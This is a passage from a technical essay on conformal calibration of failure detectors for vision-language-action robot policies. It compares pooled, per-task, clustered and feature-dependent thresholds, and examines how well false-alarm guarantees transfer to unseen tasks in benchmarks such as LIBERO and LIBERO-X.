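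The tasks in a benchmark also tend to resemble each other. Three of the four WidowX tasks in *SAFE* consist of placing one object in or on another. If tasks come in families, the families are the random draws, because tasks from one family are not independent evidence about a new family, just as rollouts of one task are not independent evidence about a new task. The lowest level that ten tasks from three families could support would be 25%, compared with 9.1% for ten independent tasks.

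Even a good sample becomes outdated as conditions change, so Ward and colleagues conclude that long deployments need adaptive or repeated calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberate perturbations to both the training and calibration data of a VLA failure detector to prepare it for such changes, and reports that this can improve detection when conditions shift. Perturbing known tasks widens the range of conditions in the calibration set, but it does not add draws from the population of tasks.

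A user can estimate how much the false-alarm rate might rise if the random-draw assumption is wrong. If a fraction ε of new tasks comes from outside the calibrated population, the average false-alarm rate is at most (1−ε)α + ε. With α = 10% and ε = 20%, that is 28%. A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the rate. In the ten-task population, the HCP threshold from 100 tasks at a level of 10% has an average false-alarm rate of 9%, which rises to 20% if the share of high-scoring tasks increases from 10% to 30%.

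The assumption would be most credible if the user sampled the tasks at random. A company whose robots already work in homes could randomly select 50 instructions from its customer log, keep them out of the detector's training data, and collect a few successes on each. At a level of 5%, HCP would then set the threshold at the 96.9th percentile, which is not much stricter than pooling. The guarantee would cover new requests as long as customers kept asking for the same kinds of things. It would not cover instructions on which the robot never succeeded during the collection, where a working alarm matters most.

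## Whether splitting by task is worth the data it costs

Researchers often collect too little data for per-task thresholds. In its LIBERO experiments, *SAFE* holds out 20 of the 50 rollouts of each seen task. The table's per-task estimate of the successes available for calibration is 20 times each policy's average success rate. The pooled estimate is seven times that, because there are seven seen tasks.

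| Policy | Success rate | Successes per task | Lowest per-task level | Successes from seven tasks | Lowest pooled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.7% | 20 × 0.537 ≈ 11 | 1/12 = 8.3% | 75 | 1.3% |
| π0-FAST | 60.2% | 20 × 0.602 ≈ 12 | 1/13 = 7.7% | 84 | 1.2% |
| π0 | 85.2% | 20 × 0.852 ≈ 17 | 1/18 = 5.6% | 119 | 0.8% |

Calibrating at a 5% level requires at least 19 successful rollouts. The average task has fewer than that with all three policies, while the pool has several times the required number. Even π0 has only an 18% chance of succeeding in at least 19 of the 20 held-out rollouts on a task with its average success rate. A time-varying band would leave fewer successes for calibration, because some are needed to set its mean and spread.

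The shortfall is not large for an average task. Reaching 19 successes would take about 36 held-out rollouts with OpenVLA, 32 with π0-FAST and 23 with π0. Over seven tasks, that means 112, 84 and 21 extra rollouts, respectively, which is little work in a simulator.

Tasks that fail more often need more rollouts for their own thresholds, because calibration uses only the successful ones. Holding out a third of the WidowX rollouts in *SAFE* would leave the eggplant and spoon tasks about 29 and 26 successes for calibration, enough for their own 5% thresholds. The carrot and cube tasks, which account for 77% of the failures and so most need their own thresholds, would have only 14 or 15 successes each, which is too few.

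### How different tasks must be before splitting pays

Calibrating a task separately replaces the fixed error of a pooled threshold with the random error of a threshold based on few rollouts. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) describes the same problem in classification, where per-class thresholds are less precise when each class has few calibration samples.

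The false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, which determines the size of the random error. At a level of 5%, the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points with 19 successes, 3.4 with 39 and 2.1 with 100. If a user judges a threshold by its typical distance from the intended false-alarm rate, a separate threshold is better for a task with 19 successes once the pooled threshold gives that task a false-alarm rate above about 10%. With 100 successes, a separate threshold is better above about 7%.

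Small differences between tasks are enough to produce these rates. If scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier ten-task example, and the pooled threshold is right for most tasks, a task reaches a 10% false-alarm rate when its successes score about a third of a standard deviation above the others. In that example, the tenth task's successes scored two standard deviations above the others.

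Splitting off a task that is similar to the others makes the detector worse. In the same example, with 19 successes, the detection rate falls from 80% to 72% and accuracy does not improve.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off in image classification. The classifier outputs a set of possible labels for each image, and a set that omits the true label corresponds to a false alarm. The target error rate was 10%. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's error rate and that target across 1,000 object classes in ImageNet.

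| Calibration images per class | One threshold for all classes | One threshold per class | One threshold per cluster of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With 10 images per class, separate thresholds were less accurate than a shared one. With 20, accuracy was about equal, but separate thresholds were much less useful because their prediction sets averaged 23 labels, compared with 1.9 for the shared threshold. In failure detection, a set that large is equivalent to an alarm that misses most failures.

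The break-even point also depends on the score. The table uses a simple score based on the probability of the true label. With another score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the true one, the shared threshold was off by only 2.6 points, and separate thresholds were still slightly further off with 75 images per class. This supports the earlier argument for improving the score. The more comparable the scores are, the more data a user needs before splitting helps.

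### Shared and separate thresholds on ten robot tasks

A simulation experiment published in May 2026 compared shared and separate thresholds on ten LIBERO tasks with different grocery items. It tested a filter, similar to a failure detector, that decides whether the robot may carry out its next planned movement. The VLA OpenVLA-OFT proposes several short plans, and a verifier picks the best one. A small network then uses camera images, the plan and the task's identity to predict the risk that the plan will cause excessive contact force. The robot executes the plan only if the predicted risk is no higher than a threshold.

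The researchers set the thresholds to limit violations (excessive force) to 5%. They repeatedly split their data into new training, calibration and test sets and counted how often the limit held.

| | No filter | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans executed | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| Executed-violation rate | 8.6% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Task success | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Resamples in which the limit held, worst task | – | 71% | 93% |
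| Resamples in which the limit held, median task | – | 93% | 96% |

Separate thresholds did not reduce violations overall. They made the filter stricter on the hard tasks and looser on some easy ones, and lowered the share of plans executed by six percentage points and task success by two. Under the shared threshold, the three tasks with ketchup, milk and tomato sauce accounted for 87% of the cases in which the limit did not hold. Separate thresholds raised the share of resamples in which the limit held to at least 93% on each of these tasks.

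A limit can fail in 29% of resamples without contradicting the theory, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The 93% figure suggests that the separate thresholds were stricter than an average guarantee requires. The hundreds of resamples also reuse the same simulated data, so they are not independent experiments.

The separate thresholds ranged from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese. They would differ even if every predicted risk were exact, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the network's scores meant very different things on the two tasks. If a task is safe enough, the robot can execute nearly every plan and stay below 5%, so the threshold can be high. On a dangerous task, the robot has to reject all but the safest plans. By contrast, a failure detector's threshold is set using only successful rollouts, so the frequency of failures has no direct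 effect on it.

The same experiment shows that tasks can also differ in what counts as a violation. Of the expert demonstrations with butter, 92% exceeded a fixed force limit of 50 newtons, which had seemed reasonable for light objects. Fixed limits like this one inflated the violation rate about fivefold. The researchers therefore gave each task its own limit, set 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the peak forces in its expert demonstrations, with a minimum of 50 newtons. The limit for butter is 260 newtons. Setting these limits also requires data. Percentile estimates from five demonstrations differed from estimates based on 50 by an average of 23%, and estimates from 25 demonstrations differed by an average of 8%.

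#### What the filter's theorem bounds

The theorem behind the filter promises more than its proof delivers. It states that at most 5% of the plans the robot executes will be violations. The calibration rule, a variant of conformal prediction called conformal risk control, instead limits the chance that the robot both executes a plan and commits a violation. The two are related by

P(violation | executed) = P(executed and violation) / P(executed).

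The violation rate among executed plans is the probability that a plan is both executed and violating, divided by the share of plans executed, so it is the larger of the two whenever the filter rejects anything. If the robot executes 74% of its plans, a 5% limit on the joint probability allows a violation rate of up to 6.8% among executed plans. If it executes 41%, the same limit allows up to 12.2%.

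The gap is largest on the tasks the filter is meant to make safer. The next table uses the reported results for the three hardest tasks under the shared threshold, assuming that the "conditional" violation rates are shares of executed plans.

| Task | Plans executed | Violations among executed plans | Executed and violating, share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | 54% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Tomato sauce | 41% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
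| Milk | 52% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

On this reading, the tomato sauce and milk tasks meet the rule's limit, although about one in ten of their executed plans is a violation. To meet the stated promise for tomato sauce, a user would have to limit the joint event to about 2%. That requires at least 48 calibration examples for the task instead of 19, and more if the stricter threshold makes the robot execute fewer plans.

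The results for held-out tasks have a related problem. The researchers trained the network on seven tasks and tested it on the three hardest. They report that the limit held in 74% of resamples for tomato sauce, 71% for milk and 42% for ketchup, with median violation rates of 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. A median above 5% means the rate exceeded 5% in at least half of the resamples, so the percentages for tomato sauce and milk must refer to some other quantity, possibly the joint one. The same doubt applies to the improvement from 71% to 93%, which is good evidence that separate thresholds helped the worst tasks but weaker evidence that they kept violations among executed plans below 5%.

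All of these results come from simulation. For small datasets, the researchers themselves recommend the shared threshold.

### Grouping tasks with similar scores

A user with too little data for ten thresholds might have enough for three. Ding and colleagues propose clustered conformal prediction, which groups classes with similar scores and sets one threshold per group. For robot failure detectors, each task would be treated as a class.

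1. Split the calibration successes at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each task by several percentiles of its rollout maxima, including the one at 1−α.
3. Group tasks with similar percentiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. In the second part, pool the successes within each group and set the group's threshold with the usual conformal formula.
5. Give tasks with too few successes for step 2 a threshold based on all tasks in the second part.

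The guarantee holds for each group on average, so one task in the group could still have a rate above α.

Ding and colleagues also prove a bound for single tasks. Suppose that, for any cutoff, the shares of successful rollouts above it differ by at most ε between any two tasks in a group. The group's false-alarm rate is an average over its tasks, so at least one task has a rate of α or less. No other task can exceed that one by more than ε, and therefore

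FPR_k ≤ α + ε for every task k in the group.

The value of ε is unknown, and a user with only 20 successes from each of two tasks cannot confirm that it is small enough to make the bound useful. With that little data, the observed shares typically differ by about 0.25 at some cutoff even if the tasks have identical score distributions. Tasks that use the general threshold have no guarantee of their own, and they tend to be the ones that the robot rarely completes.

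Clustering suits large collections of tasks better than small ones. Ding and colleagues used settings meant to give each group at least 150 calibration examples, which is more than *SAFE*'s seven LIBERO tasks supply in total. With ten tasks, the same settings would reserve only 12% of the successes for finding the groups. At a level of 5%, a task needs 19 of these reserved successes to join a group, so it needs about 160 overall, more than eight times as many as it needs for its own threshold. With 200 tasks, 20 successes on each and a level of 10%, the settings give seven groups with about 156 calibration successes each. Ding and colleagues recommend clustering when classes have about 20 to 75 examples each, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100.

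For a few tasks, the user can choose the groups by hand before looking at any scores. This uses no calibration data and gives the same guarantee for each group. At OpenVLA's average success rate, splitting *SAFE*'s seven seen tasks into groups of four and three would leave about 43 and 32 successes, enough for a 5% threshold in each. Grouping by a property likely to affect the score, such as task length, would make more sense than grouping by the object the robot handles.

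An algorithm can also learn the groups from sensor data. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, tested this on a simulated vehicle that drives over normal and slippery ground. They wanted regions that would contain the vehicle's next state at least 90% of the time. A single threshold gave 100% coverage on normal ground but only 62 to 72% on slippery ground, and it made the regions on normal ground 40 to 53 times as large as necessary. They then trained a decision tree to group situations by speed, action and camera view, and set a threshold for each group. Coverage rose to between 91 and 94% on slippery ground and fell to about 91% on normal ground.

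The guarantee holds for each branch because one dataset determined the branches and another determined the thresholds. But Marques and Berenson required at least 300 examples in each branch just to build the tree, and had at least 176,000 calibration examples for each test because every step of a simulated drive counts as one. A failure detector gets only one example from each rollout, the maximum, so a detector with 75 successful rollouts cannot learn its groups this way.

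### Rescaling scores before pooling

A user can put the scores of all tasks on a common scale and pool them instead of setting a separate threshold for each task. The simplest way is to take the maximum score from each of a task's successful runs, subtract the mean of these maxima from each of the task's scores, and divide by the standard deviation of the maxima. A single pooled threshold on the rescaled scores then corresponds to a different raw threshold for each task.

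As with a time-varying band, the mean and standard deviation should come from rollouts kept out of the pooled calibration set. The pooled threshold then keeps its marginal guarantee, but it gains a task-conditional guarantee only if the rescaled scores have the same distribution on every task. If the distributions differ by at most ε at any cutoff, the α + ε bound for clusters applies, with all tasks in one cluster.

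Rescaling needs less data than separate thresholds because an average is easier to estimate than an extreme percentile. Suppose each task in the ten-task example has 20 successes and the user knows the standard deviation is 1. The user estimates each task's mean from ten successes and pools the other ten from every task, 100 in all, to set one threshold. If we ignore sampling error in the pooled threshold, the highest false-alarm rate among the ten tasks has an even chance of exceeding about 10.5%, and the detector catches 77% of failures on average. With separate thresholds, each set from 19 successes, the figures are 13% and 72%.

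Rescaling can also produce a finite threshold where per-task calibration cannot. With OpenVLA's 11 successes per task, a user could estimate each task's mean from five and pool the other six, giving 42 successes across seven tasks. That is enough for a pooled level of 5%, although five successes give only a rough estimate of the mean and an even rougher one of the standard deviation.

Rescaling works less well if the tasks' score distributions have different shapes. Suppose that successes on nine tasks score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On the tenth task, 90% of successes do the same, but in the other 10% the robot drops something, recovers, and scores around 4. Ordinary pooling at 5% gives this task a false-alarm rate of 13.5%. Rescaling by each task's exact mean and standard deviation reduces it to 8.5%, still well above the target, because rescaling corrects the distribution's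 position and width but doesn't remove the bump of high scores.

Replacing each score with its rank among the task's own successes is a more flexible rescaling that could remove the bump, but it is equivalent to per-task calibration and needs the same minimum number of rollouts. Rescaling saves data only if we assume that the tasks' score distributions have something in common, so the saving is only as reliable as that assumption.

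### Thresholds that depend on features of the rollout

A threshold can also vary with facts about a rollout that are known before it starts, such as the task, the lighting or the expected length. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for choosing such a threshold, which can be applied to a failure detector.

1. Choose the features before looking at the calibration scores.
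2. Add the new rollout to the calibration successes, with a hypothetical maximum S.
3. Fit a threshold that is a weighted sum of the features. The fit penalizes each score above the threshold by 1−α per unit of distance and each score below it by α per unit, so only about a fraction α of the scores end up above.
4. Find the largest S that does not exceed its own fitted threshold. The alarm sounds if the actual score goes higher.

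Including the hypothetical score treats the new rollout like the old ones, which makes the guarantee exact. Gibbs and colleagues compared their method in simulations with an ordinary fit that leaves this score out, and found that the ordinary fit could make far more errors than intended, even with fairly large samples.

If the only features are labels for separate tasks, the method amounts to per-task calibration, and a task with 11 successes still gets an infinite threshold at the 5% level. The advantage comes from overlapping groups. If a robot does ten tasks under three kinds of lighting, separate thresholds for all 30 combinations would require at least 570 successes at the 5% level. With one feature for each task and each kind of lighting, the method covers 13 groups and could require far fewer. It would then limit false alarms for pouring averaged over all lighting, and for evening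 light averaged over all tasks, but not for pouring in evening light.

For a collection of groups, the version without randomization guarantees

α − (number of groups) / ((n+1) · w_G) ≤ P(false alarm | success, group G) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration successes and w_G is the group's share of successes. The upper limit holds at any sample size. The lower one describes how cautious the threshold might be. With 13 groups, 390 successes and a group that makes up a tenth of them, the term subtracted from α is 33 percentage points. The method could then be so strict that it almost never raises an alarm on that group, and the theorem would still hold. A randomized version gives a false-alarm rate of exactly α, but two identical rollouts may then get different verdicts.

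A user can reduce the data needed further by choosing fewer features than there are tasks. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* last between 200 and 500 steps. A threshold that depends on a constant and the length L has only two numbers to fit and can rise with length. The guarantee then covers any mix of successes reweighted by a nonnegative linear function of length, such as L − 200, which favors the longest tasks, or 500 − L, which favors the shortest. This prevents false alarms from being concentrated on long tasks in general, but a single long task can still have too many.

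This is a form of protection against covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the behavior of the scores for each input stays the same. A household that asks for more long tasks would be an example, but a worn gripper that raises scores on every task would not. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the user has to know and specify the possible shifts in advance, and that the method gives larger prediction sets partly because its guarantee is stronger.

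*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input. In robotics, one such group might be successful rollouts in which the robot recovered from a mistake, which nobody can identify at the start. The extension adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample size and is larger when there are more groups or a group is rare.

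### Calibration data from the wrong conditions

The per-task guarantee requires calibration and deployment to match within each task. When they don't, the extra data can be worth little, as Sharma and Dutta (2026) show for image classifiers in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* They studied three families of models that match images to written labels. They calibrated the models on about 25 photographs of each of 1,000 kinds of object and tested them on sketches of the same objects, aiming to include the true label 90% of the time.

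With one shared threshold, all three models included the true label in their prediction sets for about 86% of the sketches, slightly below the 90% target. Coverage was 0% for the worst classes and below 70% for 10 to 12% of classes. Sharma and Dutta simulated a classifier that met that target on every class and found that, with 50 test images per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance.

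They then tried several remedies on the sketches, with these results for one of the models, CLIP.

| Thresholds | True label included, all classes | True label included, worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Per cluster, from photographs | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Per class, from labeled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

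Separate thresholds for each class, calibrated on photographs, raised the worst class's coverage on other photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. On sketches, they made the prediction sets much larger and still left the worst class with poor coverage. The thresholds that worked for photographs barely correlated with those needed for sketches (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). Clustering the classes did not help either, so the main problem was that different classes were hard in sketches, rather than that each class had too little data.

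Accuracy on the sketches tracked the failures, but a user can measure it only by labeling sketches. Neither accuracy nor confidence on photographs identified the classes that would fail. Fifteen labeled sketches per class raised the worst class to about 53%, and with five or fewer the thresholds were infinite.

Separate thresholds are probably easier to use for robot tasks than for image classes. A robot's instruction usually specifies its task, while a classifier has to predict the class, and a benchmark of ten tasks has fewer extreme cases than one of 1,000 classes. But the per-task thresholds of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues produced far too many false alarms when the test scenes changed. If a robot will leave the laboratory, 19 successful runs per task from the place where it will work may be more useful than 100 from the laboratory.

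## Whether thresholds set on known tasks hold on new ones

When a robot starts a new task, a multitask detector usually uses a threshold set on other tasks. Park and colleagues describe this as standard practice, because there are no rollouts of the new task yet, and Ma and colleagues do the same. No theorem bounds the resulting false-alarm rate unless the new task is drawn at random from the same population as the known ones, so researchers have to measure it. In the largest such experiment, with 218 tasks, the false-alarm rate on new tasks was 1.5 to 2 times the chosen level in most settings.

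### A first check on a handful of tasks

*SAFE* tested whether thresholds set on known tasks hold on new ones, using five combinations of policy and benchmark. It calibrated the time-varying band on held-out successful rollouts from seen tasks, then plotted, for each level α, the share of successful rollouts on unseen tasks that raised no alarm. If the band held on unseen tasks, this share would be about 1−α.

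The *SAFE* detectors came close to that line with OpenVLA in LIBERO and with a version of π0 in SimplerEnv, the simulator that includes the WidowX arm. They fell below it with π0 and π0-FAST in LIBERO and with π0-FAST on the real arm, raising more false alarms than the level allows. None of the competing detectors matched the line in all five settings either. *SAFE* attributes the gap to a possible difference in score distributions between the calibration and test tasks.

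The two good results are weak evidence, because the plots show a single random split into seen and unseen tasks. LIBERO has three unseen tasks and SimplerEnv has one for each robot arm. If a tenth of all tasks score high, as in the earlier ten-task example, three randomly chosen unseen tasks would include no high-scoring task 73% of the time, and the threshold would then appear to hold.

A detector can have a good AUROC on new tasks and still raise too many false alarms. With π0 in LIBERO, one of the two *SAFE* detectors had an AUROC of 0.74 on seen tasks and 0.73 on unseen ones, averaged over three divisions, yet the band produced too many false alarms in the division that *SAFE* plotted. A shift that raises all of a new task's scores can leave the AUROC unchanged but increase false alarms.

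### Stable averages and unstable alarms

Park and colleagues are more optimistic. They say the scores of successful rollouts remain stable across seen and unseen tasks, which suggests thresholds transfer well in practice. As evidence, they plot the average score of successful rollouts at each step for OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO. The average stays low on both seen and unseen tasks.

However, an alarm depends on a rollout's peak score, and averaging over rollouts flattens peaks that occur at different times. Suppose successful rollouts normally score 0.1, but on a new task one in five jumps to 0.9 for a twentieth of its length, at a random moment. The average score rises only from 0.1 to 0.108, a change too small to notice in a plot. But with a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises from zero to 20%.

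The accuracy figures in the same paper are more informative. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy B and also weighted accuracy W, which weights successes and failures by how often they occur. If a share s of the test rollouts succeed, these two numbers determine the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = 1 − B − (W − B)/(2s − 1).

The table applies this formula to their results for π0 in LIBERO, using the policy's overall success rate of 84%. The results are averages over levels of 15%, 20% and 25%, so the nominal rate is 20%.

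| Detector | Estimated false-alarm rate, seen tasks | Estimated false-alarm rate, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 6% | 7% |
| *SAFE*, summed score | 6% | 10% |
| *SAFE*, score between 0 and 1 | 11% | 51% |

These estimates are rough because the success rate on the unseen tasks may differ from 84%, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large for that difference to explain. Park and colleagues' detector kept its false alarms low on new tasks, while one of the *SAFE* detectors, trained on the same kind of data, interrupted about half of the successful runs.

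Their own detector did worse on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, where the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate below 10% on seen tasks and about 27% on unseen ones. On the real robot, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.97 for the other. The false-alarm rates there were therefore at most 17% and 6%, even if the detector caught every failure, and both are below the nominal 20%. Thresholds seem to transfer for some detectors on some benchmarks, but a user has no obvious way to tell in advance whether they will.

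### Fourteen runs with 218 tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a much larger set of tasks. Its detector, VLA-TuG, computes a failure score from a VLA's internal activations. It learns only from the part of a failed rollout before the failure becomes apparent, so that it recognizes early signs of failure. The calibration experiment uses 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, with ten rollouts per task. The policy, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, failed in 58% of the rollouts.

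They held out 43 individual tasks in three runs, and 56 tasks whose combination of skill, object and goal never occurred in training in another three. In each of the other eight runs, they held out one complete skill, such as stacking or pushing a button. On the seen tasks, they used 80% of the rollouts to train the detector and choose its final version, 10% to calibrate it and 10% to test it.

They compared a constant conformal threshold, set on rollout maxima, with the functional band from *SAFE*. The table gives the false-alarm rates averaged over the 14 runs.

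| Level | Constant threshold, seen tasks | Constant threshold, unseen tasks | Band, seen tasks | Band, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 21.9% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 18.0% | 30.7% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 27.8% | 54.1% |

On seen tasks, both methods had average false alarm rates slightly below the set level, as the theorem predicts. On unseen tasks, both exceeded the level every time. The excess was about 5 percentage points at a level of 10% and more than 24 points at 30%, so the absolute error is smaller for users who want few false alarms.

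Podolinsky and colleagues also count the runs in which the measured rate stayed within the level. With the constant threshold at 20%, this happened in only 8 of 14 runs on seen tasks, and they warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But a guarantee on the average rate allows about half of the calibration sets to produce a rate above the level. Each run had 66 to 90 successes for calibration and presumably a similar number for testing. With 80 of each, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 7.2 points, so the misses on seen tasks are roughly what a working method would produce.

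On the unseen tasks, however, the average itself was too high. The constant threshold stayed within the 20% level in 3 of 14 runs and within the 30% level in none. The contact-force filter in the previous section similarly failed to meet its limit in most resamples on one of its held-out tasks.

### What Learn-then-Test adds

The third method in the comparison, Learn-then-Test, limits the false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold with a stated confidence, and can guarantee a minimum detection rate at the same time. Podolinsky and colleagues, who use this method, count a detection only if the alarm comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. An AI model, Gemini, marked that moment in the videos.

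1. Choose a limit α on false alarms, a minimum rate d of early detection, and a confidence, here 90%.
2. List candidate thresholds. They used 181.
3. For each candidate, count the false alarms among the calibration successes, and compute the probability of so few if the true rate were α.
4. Count the late or missed alarms among the calibration failures, and compute the probability of so few if the true early-detection rate were d.
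5. Accept the candidate only if both probabilities are very small. They tested candidates in order from 40 starting points, stopping each sequence at its first failure, with a cutoff of 0.1/40 = 0.0025.
6. Use the accepted threshold with the most early detections in the calibration set. If no candidate passes, abstain, meaning that the method returns no threshold.

With 90% probability over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets. Like the conformal guarantee, this one holds only for rollouts exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, so it doesn't cover the unseen tasks.

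The method gets its confidence by setting much higher thresholds. With 80 calibration successes and a false-alarm limit of 20%, it accepts a threshold only if at most 6 of them set off the alarm, whereas the conformal formula allows 15. At a limit of 10%, it allows one and the conformal formula allows seven. Podolinsky and colleagues found no threshold that passed at 10% in any run, for any early-detection target they tried. On their real robot, with only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, the false-alarm test alone would reject every threshold at limits below about 35%.

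Learn-then-Test returned a threshold in 7 of 14 runs at each false-alarm limit (15%, 20% and 30%). All of these thresholds met both targets on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in 6, 5 and 6 of the 7 runs, respectively. The paper's abstract compares the best of these results, 86%, with at most 21% for the other methods, but its full results show that the band stayed within the 15% limit in 29% of runs.

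Learn-then-Test's large apparent advantage on new tasks mostly reflects its lower false-alarm rate on seen tasks. The next table pairs each Learn-then-Test result with a constant conformal threshold that had a similar false-alarm rate on seen tasks.

| Method and nominal limit | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
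| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |

Within each pair, the methods perform almost identically on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test stays under 20% on those tasks because it targets about 10% on seen ones, and a user could get much the same result by running conformal calibration at 10%. These figures give no evidence that Learn-then-Test thresholds transfer better.

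The scoring also favors Learn-then-Test. Its percentages cover only the runs in which it returned a threshold, which are the runs where the detector did well on the calibration data. Conformal calibration always returns a threshold, so its percentages cover all 14 runs. Learn-then-Test abstained in half of the runs partly because Podolinsky and colleagues chose to report the highest early-detection target that it could certify in at least half of them. It might have certified a lower target in more runs.

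The fourteen runs also contain only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, because the three runs with new individual tasks use the same 43 tasks and the three with new combinations use the same 56. Podolinsky and colleagues treat the percentages as trends rather than precise rates.

Learn-then-Test does offer something that conformal calibration on successes can't. A guaranteed detection rate makes it possible to say how often an alarm is right. If a share f of rollouts fail, then

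P(failure | alarm) ≥ f·d / (f·d + (1−f)·α).

If a policy fails in 58% of rollouts and its detector meets an early-detection target of 35% and a false-alarm limit of 20%, at least 71% of alarms are correct. With the same target and limit, this minimum drops to 16% for a policy that fails in only 10% of rollouts.

Abstaining when the detector can't support a target is also useful, because the operator then knows to collect more rollouts or watch the robot in person. An operator can't tell from a conformal threshold alone that a detector is useless.

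### Two reasons why new tasks set off more alarms

One possible cause of the gap is that rollouts are clustered by task, which hierarchical calibration accounts for but pooled calibration ignores. The other is that the detector was trained on the same tasks that supplied the calibration rollouts. It may have learned what success looks like on those specific tasks, and so give low scores to their successful rollouts, even unseen ones, but higher scores to successes on a new task.

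Clustering by task can explain little in LIBERO-X. The calibration sets contain 158 to 209 rollouts, about one per task, and fewer than half are successes. This is close to the one-score-per-task design, in which ordinary conformal calibration is valid for a new random task. Even if only 50 tasks supplied successes, in equal numbers, a pooled threshold set at 20% would guarantee a rate of at most 21.6% on a new task drawn at random, but Podolinsky and colleagues measured 37.2%.

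Clustering by skill could matter more. In eight of the runs, the unseen tasks all belong to a skill that is absent from calibration, so that skill has to resemble a random draw. With seven known skills supplying equal numbers of successes, the guarantee for a new random skill would be 30% at a nominal 20%. The published average combines these eight runs with the other six, so it doesn't show how much of the excess the new skills caused.

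Training on the calibration tasks remains a likely contributor, although Podolinsky and colleagues did not test it separately. The estimates for π0 in LIBERO also suggest that it contributes. Two detectors trained on rollouts from that benchmark had false-alarm rates of 7% and 51% on unseen tasks, although both had rates of 11% or less on seen tasks. Both used the same number of calibration tasks, so the difference probably comes from what each detector had learned from those tasks.

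A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the maximum scores of successful rollouts shift up or down by a random amount for each task, and individual rollouts vary randomly around the task's value, both with a standard deviation of 1. In training, the detector learns to cancel the shift on every training task. Scores on new rollouts of those tasks then have a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of successes exceed a threshold of 0.84. On new tasks the shifts remain, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and an average of 28% of successes exceed the same threshold. If new tasks also score 0.5 higher because they look unfamiliar, the rate is 40%.

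More calibration rollouts would not reduce these rates, and neither would more calibration tasks if the detector had trained on them. Hierarchical calibration would not help either, because it uses the calibration scores to estimate how much tasks differ, and training has removed those differences from the scores.

### Three separate sets of tasks

If a detector has trained on the calibration tasks but not on the new task, the calibration tasks and the new task are no longer exchangeable, even if the researchers use separate rollouts for training and calibration. The remedy is to calibrate on tasks that the detector has never trained on.

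A full test therefore needs one set of tasks for training the detector, a second for setting the threshold and a third for counting false alarms. The second and third sets should come from randomly splitting one pool of tasks. Choosing the detector's settings is part of training, so it should use only the first set.

Most robot benchmarks have too few tasks for hierarchical conformal calibration, which needs at least nine calibration tasks to give a finite threshold at a level of 10% and at least 19 at 5%.

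| Benchmark | Tasks | Left for training and testing at 10% | Left for training and testing at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm in *SAFE* | 4 | Not possible | Not possible |
| LIBERO | 10 | 1 | Not possible |
| Real arm in *SAFE* | 13 | 4 | Not possible |
| LIBERO-X | 218 | 209 | 199 |

*SAFE*, Park and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on held-out rollouts of the tasks they train on. This is a sensible use of scarce data for comparing scores, but it tests new tasks with only two of the three sets. None of these four papers uses hierarchical calibration, and neither does *SAFECAST*.

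LIBERO-X has enough tasks to separate the two causes. The experiment would need no more robot time, because Podolinsky and colleagues have released the activations and labels from their simulations, and their detector trains in about seven seconds. A researcher could train it on 110 randomly chosen tasks, calibrate on 54 others and test on the remaining 54, then repeat with new splits. Setting a second threshold on held-out rollouts of the 110 training tasks would show how many extra false alarms come from calibrating on familiar tasks. Comparing pooled and hierarchical thresholds on the 54 test tasks would show what clustering adds.

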